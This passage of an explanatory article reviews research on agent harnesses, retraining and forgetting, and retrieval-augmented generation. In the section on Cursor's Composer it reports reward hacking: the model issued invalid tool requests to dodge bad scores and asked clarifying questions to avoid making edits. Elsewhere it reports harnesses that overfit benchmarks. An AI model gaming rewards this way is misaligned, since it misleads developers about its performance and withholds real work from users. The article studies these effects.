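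OpenAI replies that it trains its models to keep their reasoning during a conversation and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. A harness that throws the reasoning away therefore tests a model under conditions that users of those products never encounter. The Duke result does little to weaken this argument, because the handmade harness contained strategies for a particular game. ARC Prize describes the Provider Adapter as only preserving and condensing what the model has produced.

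Comparing scores from different harnesses can overstate the gain from a new model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated claim that Astra had scored 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the 92-point difference combined the effects of a new model and a new harness. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about 55 points more than Sol.

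Both scores are valid measurements of the same weights in different systems. The 62.7% is the right score for comparing Astra with Sol or with another company's model in that harness. The 99.9% is the better estimate of what Astra can do on these games, because a capability score depends on how well the test elicits the model's ability. ARC Prize does not claim that either score shows Astra is a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

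Other benchmarks show smaller effects. On the software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15%. OpenAI reports a gain of at most 3% on the same benchmark from switching to the programming interface it recommends for keeping a model's reasoning. The effects may be smaller because an agent that repairs software can reread the files it has changed, while in the games much of what the model has learned exists only in its reasoning.

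Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. Tuning a harness for each model makes the models difficult to compare, and the tuning may suit the benchmark more than the work the benchmark is meant to represent.

### Harnesses that other agents improve

Developers have usually improved harnesses by reading records of failed runs and editing the code. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave this job to a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6. The agent reads the code, scores and full run records of every earlier harness, looks for causes of failure and writes new versions. A program tests each version on a set of search tasks and stores the results for the next round. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds. The model inside the harness keeps the same weights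 throughout.

Giving the agent the full run records improved the harnesses much more than giving it summaries. In text classification, the median harness scored 50.0% on the search tasks when the agent could read the records and 34.6% when it had only code and scores. Adding summaries of the runs to the code and scores raised the result by just 0.3 points. On new test items, the chosen harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best handmade one, and added less than a quarter as many tokens to the model's input.

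Lee and colleagues also tested whether a harness carries over to other models. They searched for a mathematics harness using one small model, GPT-OSS-20B, and then tried it on 200 new olympiad-level problems with that model and four others. All five improved, by an average of 4.7 points. However, the harness also supplied examples from a collection of at least 500,000 solved problems, and an ordinary keyword search of that collection alone added 3.4 points. The automatic search for a better harness therefore contributed about 1.3 points.

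On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code, 74.7% in Terminus-KIRA, a strong handmade harness, and 76.4% in the automatically improved harness. The comparison with the automatically improved harness is weak evidence, because Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for improvements and to measure the final score. They checked the harness's code for text copied from particular tasks, but a harness can adapt to a benchmark without containing such text.

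In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a similar method with trying each task several times. They gave every method a budget of five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark, and averaged the results over three models. The system had to judge its own work in one condition and could use the benchmark's tests in the other, where a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

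| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt in the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness improved for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A harness revised for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Without tests, the shared harness was slightly worse than the original. With tests, a single attempt in the improved harness succeeded 69.7% of the time, only about two percentage points above the original, so most of the rise to 79.0% came from making several attempts. Wang and colleagues also found that the harnesses generalised poorly to tasks outside the search, so a developer would struggle to recoup the cost of the search by reusing the harness on new tasks.

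The method did better on long games. With the same budget, revising the harness for each game beat repeated revision in a fixed harness by 80% on ARC-AGI-3 and by 11% on another set of games. Wang and colleagues suggest that games suit the method because they are hard and unfamiliar, and because they give detailed feedback at every stage.

An improved harness can make a model more reliable without greatly widening the range of tasks it can solve. Kim and colleagues separated these effects by running each task up to 128 times. On LawBench, where a model predicts criminal charges from the facts of a case, their improved harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's success on a single attempt by 25 points. With 64 attempts per case, the gain shrank to 3 points, because the model eventually found most of the right answers with the original harness too. GPT-OSS-20B with the improved harness also beat the larger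 GPT-OSS-120B by 16 points on single attempts, but over 64 attempts it solved 56% of the cases and the larger model solved 60%.

The range of tasks the model could solve grew more on the hard tasks in AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated phone and web applications. The share of tasks solved at least once within 128 attempts rose from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. Kim and colleagues point out that a harness for such tasks also affects what the model observes, as in the *Blow Out* example. In a classification task, a harness can only rearrange information that the system already has.

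Their LawBench harness also shows that a rule that helps on one task can fail on another. When a dataset had at least 30 short labels, the harness used a prompt that allowed several labels in one answer. This suited criminal cases, which can involve more than one charge. The rule also applied to Banking77, a set of customer requests that each have exactly one correct label. The model sometimes gave a wrong label alongside the right one, which counted as an error. Over 64 attempts, the harness scored 11 points lower than the simple original.

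*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) reports worse overfitting on mathematics tasks, where it accounted for an average of 89% of the gains. Some harnesses used fixed recipes that exploited how the benchmark generates its questions, and the most extreme ones stopped calling the model. Fresh questions from the same generator would not expose this, because the recipes work on them too. To discourage such shortcuts, *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) searches on five benchmarks from different fields at once and tests the result on five others.

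### Do stronger models need less harness?

A stronger model might plan, take notes and check its work without help, and some of the Astra results fit this idea. In the Standard harness, the model wrote notes on objects, rules and planned moves in its own code-like shorthand. The Provider Adapter's advantage also fell from 80.5 points at low effort to 35.9 at maximum effort, so more reasoning made up for part of the missing history. Epoch AI likewise finds that the choice of harness matters more for weaker models.

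*Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) describes a harness developed using only a weaker Qwen model. The harness raised that model's success rate from 29.2% to 78.0% and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 84.4% to 93.6%. Gemini gained 9.2 points to Qwen's 48.8, but it had much less room to improve. The two models differ far less in the share of failures the harness removed, which was 69% for Qwen and 59% for Gemini.

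A model has to be able to follow its harness to benefit from it, so the weakest models do not always gain the most. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu et al., 2026) compared how much six models gained when a harness collected written instructions from earlier tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the mid-range Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points, the much smaller Qwen3-32B gained 4.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. Opus was already near its ceiling. Qwen3-32B had plenty of room to improve, but it opened the relevant instructions in only 25% of cases, compared with about 96% for strong models, and when it did open them, it followed them less and less as the task went on.

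Which model wrote the instructions mattered much less. Changing that model changed the score by at most 3.1 points on any of the three benchmarks, and instructions from Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model in the study, helped about as much as those from Opus 4.6.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a better harness helped the stronger model more. Lee and colleagues list scores for two models in both Terminus 2 and the later Terminus-KIRA. With the later harness, Opus 4.6 gained 11.8 points, rising from 62.9% to 74.7%, while the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 5.4 points, rising from 28.3% to 33.7%. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) offers a possible explanation: on short, simple tasks a harness mainly compensates for a weak model's gaps, while on complex tasks it lets a strong model use abilities that it could not otherwise apply.

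Extra components can also fail to help a modest model. In a competition for ARC-AGI-3 systems, ARC Prize awarded a prize to an entry built on its own template for GPT-OSS-120B. The entry's best run had all the extra components switched off.

The right harness therefore depends on the task and the particular model, as well as on how strong the model is. Models differ in how they format tool calls and how long they explore before acting, so a harness tuned for one often does worse with another. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* also cites audits of dozens of harness releases with the model unchanged, in which manual tuning frequently stopped improving the system or made it worse at tasks it had handled before.

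## What retraining and editing the model change

A better harness helps a model use what its weights already contain, but to add a skill or a fact to the model itself, a developer has to change the weights. Every other task depends on the same weights, so the change can accidentally damage other skills.

### Why one change affects many answers

Training measures the error in a model's output as a single number, the loss. It then moves each weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

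new w = w − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this for batch after batch of examples.

Suppose a model has only two weights, both equal to 1. Its answer to an old question is w₁ + w₂, and the right answer is 2. Its answer to a new question is w₁ alone, and the right answer is 3. Training on the new question raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, which corrects the new answer but changes the old one from 2 to 4. The values w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would answer both questions correctly, but training finds them only if it also includes the old question.

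Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. One remedy, called replay, is to include old examples in the new training. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys others, such as penalising changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks or giving each task its own part of the network. It cites a recipe combining a little replay with a learning-rate schedule, with which models of up to 10 billion weights learned from new text with almost no loss on the old.

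Part of the measured forgetting can be reversed. Hou and colleagues describe an experiment in which the model had kept the knowledge but no longer applied it properly to the task. Freezing the network's bottom layers during training largely prevented the problem. This kind of forgetting is closer to a change in behaviour than to a loss of capability.

### Four ways to change the weights

| Method | What goes in | What it optimises | Where it fails |
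|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Questions with example answers | The probability of the example answers | It can overwrite old skills and copy flaws in the examples |
| Reinforcement learning | Questions and a scoring rule | The score of the model's own answers | It needs a reliable score and some successful attempts |
| Self-distillation | Questions with example answers | Agreement with a copy of the model that has seen the example | It needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt |
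| Direct editing | A single fact | The new answer, with as small a change as possible | Other facts may change, or related ones may fail to |

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss

L = −Σ log p(next token of the example | question and earlier tokens)

The model learns to continue the example's text rather than text it wrote itself. If the examples contain only short answers, the model also learns to answer briefly. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical questions whose answers came without reasoning. Its accuracy on medical questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273.

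In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to one question and a rule scores them. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that question.

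Self-distillation uses example answers without making the model copy them. A copy of the model, called the teacher, is given the question and an example answer, while the model being trained is given only the question and writes its own response. At each token, training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a model that chose the right software tool in 42% of cases. When given a matching example, it chose correctly every time, so it could serve as its own teacher. On the medical questions, self-distillation raised Olmo's accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of its reasoning length.

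Self-distillation needed about 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning and took four times as long. It did worse on a 3-billion-parameter model, but scored four points higher at 7 billion parameters and seven points higher at 14 billion. It also worked poorly for turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for some of its failures: the method carries over some of the original model's errors, whereas supervised fine-tuning can replace them.

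Direct editing calculates a change to a small part of the network instead of training on many examples. Within a layer, the network multiplies an input by a grid of weights W. Suppose the input k represents "São Paulo's twin city", and the layer should now return v, which leads to the answer "Buenos Aires". The smallest change to W that does this is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

For any other input x, the layer's output changes by (v − Wk) × (kᵀx)/(kᵀk). The last fraction measures how much x overlaps with k. If it is zero, the output stays the same, and if it is 0.2, the output changes by a fifth as much as it does for k. This overlap helps a reworded question get the new answer, but it can also change the answer to an unrelated question about São Paulo. The reverse question, which cities are twinned with Buenos Aires, may overlap too little for its answer to change. Side effects can build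 up over many edits.

### Measuring forgetting and transfer

A tester can find out what a series of updates does by measuring accuracy on every task after each stage of training. Let R(i,j) be the accuracy on task j after stage i, where stage 0 is the model before any update. Here is an invented example with three tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 20% | 40% |
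| After training on task 1 | 70% | 24% | 38% |
| After training on task 2 | 62% | 60% | 46% |
| After training on task 3 | 58% | 51% | 66% |

Backward transfer (BWT) compares each earlier task's final score with its score just after its own training. For K tasks,

BWT = [1/(K − 1)] × Σ [R(K,k) − R(k,k)], for k from 1 to K − 1

In the example, BWT = [(58 − 70) + (51 − 60)] / 2 = −10.5 points. The negative result means later training damaged earlier skills.

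Forward transfer (FWT) compares the score on a task just before its own training with the score before any training at all:

FWT = [1/(K − 1)] × Σ [R(k−1,k) − R(0,k)], for k from 2 to K

Here FWT = [(24 − 20) + (46 − 40)] / 2 = +5 points, so training on earlier tasks helped with later ones.

Neither average measures the total gain. The model in the example ended above its starting score on every task, despite its negative backward transfer. A model that learned nothing would score zero on both averages, and so would score higher than the example model on backward transfer.

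### Eight methods compared on one model

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), by researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere, used this matrix to compare eight ways of updating a system built on Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. Some of the methods do not change the model's weights, so the study also tests when changing them is necessary.

| Method | What changes at each stage |
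|---|---|
| GEPA | The system prompt, which another process rewrites and tests |
| ACE | A written playbook that the model reads with its task |
| SFT | All the weights, through supervised fine-tuning |
| SDFT | All the weights, with the model from the previous stage as teacher |
| GRPO | All the weights, through reinforcement learning |
| SDPO | All the weights, by favouring the model's better answers over its worse ones |
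| Cartridges | A small trained block of context, while the weights stay fixed |
| In-place TTT | Some weights, briefly, as the model reads each input |

The first test used three unrelated tasks in sequence: choosing software tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions. Each stage had 500 training examples. An answer in the wrong format scored zero, so an update could lower the model's score without removing any of its knowledge.

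GEPA raised accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40% during the finance stage, but lost almost all of that gain after the biology stage. ACE followed a similar pattern but was slightly more stable. Cartridges and In-place TTT stayed flat or got worse. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three tasks. SDPO also finished above its starting scores in finance and biology, and both methods kept their tool-use scores at around 55% to 60%.

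The tool-use test had only 50 questions, so a score near 55% has a standard error of about seven points. The comparison also depends on the training settings. SFT used a tenth of SDFT's learning rate on these tasks, because a higher rate made the model collapse. After each stage, the researchers carried forward the version that did best on the current task, even if another version had forgotten less.

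The second test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia across four snapshots, from November 2025 to February 2026. Each of the three stages had 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing. Another 50 facts, which had not changed, tested whether an update damaged older knowledge.

F1 measures how closely the words in an answer match those in the correct one. It equals 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the answer's words that match and R is the share of the correct answer's words that it includes. If the correct answer is "Buenos Aires", then "City of Buenos Aires" includes both words and two extra ones, so P is 0.5, R is 1 and F1 is about 0.67. In the main test, any F1 of at least 0.5 counted as a hit, and the reported score was the average share of hits over eight attempts.

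GEPA scored highest on changed facts, with 0.18 at the first stage and 0.24 at the third, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 over the same period. Among the methods that train all the weights, GRPO adapted best, averaging 1.6 points above the original model and peaking at 6.2 points above it at the second stage. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, which suggests that its updates corrupted old knowledge.

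The paper's appendix reports a cleaner version of the test, with different results. Many of the original Wikipedia changes were cosmetic, such as a reordered list. The researchers kept only relations with a clear factual answer, used a language model to filter out unimportant edits, and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. SDFT and SDPO then no longer showed the earlier losses on unchanged facts. SFT and SDFT barely learned the changed facts. SDPO and GRPO both reached about 0.22 on them at the final stage, compared with 0.17 for the original model in SDPO's case. Reinforcement learning therefore has only a small advantage on changed facts, and SDPO nearly matched it.

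Shenfeld and colleagues had reported much better results for self-distillation on new facts. Their model answered 89% of questions about natural disasters in 2025 with every detail correct, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On questions that required the facts indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%. Differences between the tests may explain why self-distillation did better here than in the July study. The disaster facts were entirely new to the model, and the training set had about five times as much text as the source articles. In the July study, the model had to replace old answers after one pass through 500 facts, and the previous-stage teacher pulled it back towards those answers.

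The third test showed that reinforcement learning with noisy rewards can make a model less accurate. The model read a company's annual report and predicted whether its shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Share prices move for many reasons that the report does not contain, so a poor prediction can earn a reward by luck, and GRPO then reinforces it. After training year by year on reports from 2015 to 2020, the model was less accurate on both past and future years.

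SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, while its accuracy on past years stayed near 50%. The test had only 50 reports per year, and few future years remained towards the end. If the 62% came from one year, it means 31 correct predictions out of 50, compared with an average of 25 from guessing.

A final test used chains of actions in a simulated Gmail account, where each step depended on the one before. Before training, Qwen3-8B completed none of the three-step chains. After supervised fine-tuning on successful runs by a larger model, it completed 40% of them, but only 6.7% of ten-step chains. The fine-tuning therefore added a useful skill, though one that was unreliable on longer tasks.

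The paper warns that the eight methods might rank differently on larger models, or on models that reason before answering. Shenfeld and colleagues' results support this, since self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning on smaller models but better on larger ones. The July study tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off and gave each weight-training method about 16 update steps per stage in the main comparisons. Its results are evidence about particular recipes on a small model and may not carry over to the much larger models in commercial products.

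### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

Several other studies have compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning directly. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained models on one task and measured the average change in performance on others. The table gives the losses in percentage points, and a negative loss means that performance on the other tasks improved.

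| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
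| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning answers that the current model wrote. GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, but removing it made little difference in five of the six cases. Models also forgot little when trained with a simpler reinforcement method that lacks GRPO's comparison between answers. With supervised fine-tuning, models forgot much less if they generated new training answers before each pass through the data. Using a single set of answers from the original model was not enough to get this result.

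*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) explains how on-policy data could protect old skills. For example, a model might start out giving the right answer A 60% of the time, another right answer B 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards any right answer can remove the wrong answer and keep the ratio of A to B, so the model ends at about 86% A and 14% B. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use B pushes B towards 100%.

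The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved:

KL(new‖old) = Σ new(y) × ln[new(y)/old(y)]

The KL divergence from the original model is 0.36 after the reinforcement learning and 2.30 after the supervised fine-tuning, although both models are now always right. Under simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, of all the solutions that always succeed, reinforcement learning reaches the one with the smallest divergence.

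The researchers tested the idea on a small image network trained to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a right answer for an even image, so the task had many correct solutions. KL divergence, with the old model as the first term, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71% in language models. When the researchers chose supervised labels that minimised the divergence, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The choice of training answers therefore mattered more than the training method.

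*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. Fine-tuning on examples written by a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model, whose answers were already more similar to the examples. The fine-tuned Qwen model even beat the reinforcement-trained models on one science benchmark outside its training.

KL divergence may be a useful predictor of forgetting without causing it. Chen and colleagues found that the link did not always hold in their experiments. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a reinforcement-trained model kept more of its earlier skills and internal structure than a supervised one, even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's. Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot yet explain how a larger shift damages old knowledge.

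In November 2026, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) made a more direct challenge in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, arguing that earlier studies often trained supervised models too aggressively. On a tool-use task, lowering the learning rate and batch size reduced the gain in new skill by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on older tasks. When they revisited the Llama general-knowledge case, the worst in the table above, with different settings, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting.

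Chen and colleagues also tried a lower learning rate in a version of supervised fine-tuning that used the model's own answers, but the model learned too little. Joshi and colleagues changed the batch size as well. Smaller batches give the model more update steps for the same amount of data, which may explain why their models still learned the new task.

After Joshi and colleagues tuned self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning for both old and new skills, self-distillation kept an advantage on one of the three tasks. On bar exam questions, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 elsewhere, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. On chemistry questions, self-distillation gained more than supervised fine-tuning (37.0 points against 34.6) but also lost more elsewhere (3.2 against 1.4). Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of learning rates, so it is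 probably safer when a developer cannot test many settings, but supervised fine-tuning can also cause little forgetting.

Developers cannot rely on measurements from training to detect forgetting. Joshi and colleagues found that neither the loss on the new task nor the size of the weight changes distinguished the damaging runs from the safe ones, but tests of old skills did. In a check on two tasks, testing with three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests, led to the same choice of settings as testing all nine categories.

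Most of the losses were on tasks where the model had to write code, solve mathematics problems or produce other free text. Multiple-choice scores were more stable, so a test with only multiple-choice questions could miss much of the damage, including weakened safeguards.

### A coding model retrained every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model, Composer, on its users' work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. The system collects billions of tokens of user interactions with the current version and turns users' responses into rewards. It then uses these rewards to adjust all the model's weights, tests the new version for serious drops in performance, and releases it if the scores are good.

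The short cycle keeps most of the training data on-policy, since users have just been working with the same model that is being trained. Jackson and colleagues say that the reward is still noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users and reports that edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. The company gives no sample sizes or margins of error. These figures suggest a more useful product, but they do not measure success on a fixed set of tasks. For example, a user may keep an edit without noticing a mistake in it.

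Training on live use also rewarded two unwanted habits. One was making invalid tool requests on tasks that Composer was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example containing such a request, so the model learned to make them to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

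## What access to external data changes

A developer can give a system new information without retraining its model by adding a document to a collection the system can search. This takes minutes, and deleting the document reverses the change. The model's weights stay the same, so the update cannot cause the forgetting that retraining can. But the system improves only if it finds the right document and the model uses it well, and a wrong document can make its answers worse than having no document.

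### How a system finds a passage

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which has six steps.

1. A program splits the documents into short passages.
2. An encoder, which is itself a neural network, turns each passage into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and the system stores the lists in an index.
3. The encoder turns the user's question into a list of the same length. In some systems, a language model rewords the question first.
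4. The system compares the question's list with the lists in the index and ranks the passages.
5. It copies the best few passages into the model's input.
6. The model writes an answer from the question and the passages.

In step 4, the system multiplies the question's list by a passage's list, number by number, and adds the products to get the passage's score. If the question's list is (1, 2), a passage with the list (2, 1) scores 1×2 + 2×1 = 4, and a passage with the list (0, 1) scores 2. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers. BM25, an older ranking method, needs no encoder. It scores a passage by the words that the passage and the question share, and gives rare words more weight. BM25 works well for names and product codes but can miss a passage that uses different words for the same thing.

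The name RAG comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system searched 21 million passages of 100 words each from Wikipedia. It calculated the probability of an answer y to a question x by averaging over the top-ranked passages z:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x,z)

Here p(z|x) is the weight the retriever gives to a passage, proportional to e raised to the passage's score. The other term, p(y|x,z), is the probability that the model gives the answer when given that passage. With the scores 4 and 2 from the example, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If the model gives the right answer with probability 0.9 given the first passage and 0.2 given the second, the total is 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.2, or about 0.82. Many later systems skip this average and put all the chosen passages into one prompt, so the model can combine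 facts from several.

Comparing a question with every passage in a very large collection takes too long. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built CompactDS, a collection of 1.9 billion passages. Their system first runs a fast, approximate search for up to 1,000 candidates, then reranks them with a larger encoder. Reranking raised the average score on five benchmarks from 53.8% to 55.1%. Reranking with the original encoder gave an average of 53.6%, so the gain came from the larger encoder.

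In this pipeline, the system retrieves once, and the model doesn't choose what is retrieved. In a search agent, the model writes a query, reads the list of results, opens a page and chooses what to search for next. It can therefore use a name from one page to find another page, as the *Blow Out* question required. The extra steps use many more tokens. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent that searched through files used 226,000 tokens per question, compared with 5,800 for a single BM25 search.

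### Changing only the data

Lewis and colleagues tested the effect of changing the index without changing the weights. They asked the same model who held each of 82 political offices, such as the presidency of Peru, once with a copy of Wikipedia from December 2016 and once with a copy from December 2018. All 82 offices had changed hands between those dates.

| Index | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
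|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Replacing the index raised accuracy on the 2018 leaders by 64 percentage points. Retraining on changed Wikipedia facts, in the July study described above, produced much smaller gains, although the two tests are not directly comparable. The table also shows that a system still using the 2016 index in 2018 would have named the current leader in only 4% of cases.

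The same method works for facts too rare for a model to have learned reliably, and for private documents that were never in its training data. A collection can also contain worked solutions, which may help with problems that require more than looking up a fact. The model can still answer from its weights when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. On a set of real search-engine questions, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which this was the case.

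### When retrieval helps and when it hurts

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability 0.9 when it gets the right passage, 0.3 when it gets a wrong one, and 0.45 with no retrieval. If the system finds the right passage in a share r of cases, its accuracy is

0.9r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.6r

This is higher than 0.45 only if r is above 0.25. More generally, with h, w and n for the accuracy with a helpful passage, a wrong passage and no passage, retrieval helps if

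r > (n − w) / (h − w)

A better model can raise this threshold. Suppose a new model scores 0.95 with the right passage, 0.6 with a wrong one and 0.75 with none. Retrieval now improves its score only if the retriever finds the right passage in at least 43% of cases. A retriever that succeeds 35% of the time would help the old model but harm the new one, so a developer who upgrades the model should test the retriever again.

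Retrieving the wrong passages can make a model much less accurate. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a test on hard web-research questions with a fixed collection of documents. The researchers removed every document that supported a correct answer and left the irrelevant and misleading ones. Without tools, six models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts. When they searched the stripped collection, the average fell to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5's score fell the most, from 44.5% to 8.0%.

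These averages can serve as n and w in the formula. If we assume that the right evidence would bring the models to 80%, they would need to find it for about 27% of the questions before searching was worthwhile.

The search records suggest why the models did so badly. More than half of their queries were based on something that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, so the models were often checking a guess. When they found no support for a guess, they didn't return to their original answer or follow up what they had found.

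Even with the supporting documents back in the collection, the four models in this part of the study used the evidence they retrieved in only 25% to 32% of cases. The measure counts evidence as used only if it appears in the model's reasoning or answer within three rounds, so it may miss later use. Still, the result suggests that the models often relied on what they had memorised when the documents supported a different answer. Lewis and colleagues' much smaller model had mostly relied on its index, since its answers changed when the index did.

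Lyu and colleagues estimated how much accuracy a system loses when retrieval misses useful passages or returns distracting ones. For each question, they retrieved 100 passages and used the known answer to pick the three that helped the model most. On three benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 55.0% without retrieval, 63.0% with ordinary retrieval and 71.2% with those three passages. The last score is slightly higher than the 70.1% of a 70-billion-parameter model without retrieval. No real system can select passages this way without already knowing the answer, but the experiment shows that the collection often contained useful text that ordinary retrieval did not give the model.

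### Does retrieval help with reasoning?

Researchers have often claimed that retrieval adds facts but does not help with reasoning. Shao, He and colleagues (2024) found partial support for this in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, where they gave several models access to 1.4 trillion tokens of text. On factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter model using less than a tenth of this text beat a 13-billion-parameter model without retrieval. On MMLU, a broad exam that also requires reasoning, retrieval helped every model, but not enough for a smaller one to overtake a larger one. On medical exam questions, only the weakest model clearly benefited.

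Lyu and colleagues suspected that the earlier collections were the problem. Their own collection combined filtered web pages with textbooks, academic papers and mathematics. The table gives accuracy for two Llama models, with and without ten passages from this collection. MMLU Pro is a harder version of MMLU, MATH contains competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

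| Benchmark | 8B model, no retrieval | 8B model, retrieval | 70B model, no retrieval | 70B model, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 39.8% | 53.1% | 57.8% | 65.4% |
| MATH | 46.9% | 55.9% | 72.3% | 77.0% |
| GPQA physics | 26.7% | 29.4% | 64.2% | 62.0% |
| GPQA biology | 47.4% | 47.4% | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| GPQA chemistry | 25.7% | 29.0% | 50.8% | 45.4% |

Retrieval clearly helped both models on MMLU Pro and MATH. On GPQA, it helped the smaller model a little and made the larger one worse in all three subjects. The break-even formula predicts this for a model that already answers well without help. However, GPQA has only 448 questions, so the drops amount to only a few answers. QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason at length, did improve on a selected set of 198 GPQA questions, from 58.1% to 63.1%, a gain of about ten questions.

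The 8-billion-parameter model's score on MATH depended on what it could search. It scored 52.7% with only mathematical web pages and proofs, and 46.1% with only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which was slightly below its score without retrieval. Wikipedia has few worked proofs, so the difference suggests that the useful passages contained solution methods.

Two other studies support this explanation. *ReasonIR* (2025) trained an encoder to find passages that help with reasoning, which raised a small model's GPQA score by 7.1 points compared with no retrieval. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026) fetches worked examples while the model is reasoning. Across four reasoning models and three mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose or held steady as the models got more tokens to think with. The paper also ran a control with examples whose answers differed from the correct one, and concluded that copying answers did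 not explain the gains.

The claim is therefore too strong. Retrieval does not change how well a model carries out a method, but it can supply the method, which can raise scores on problems that require reasoning.

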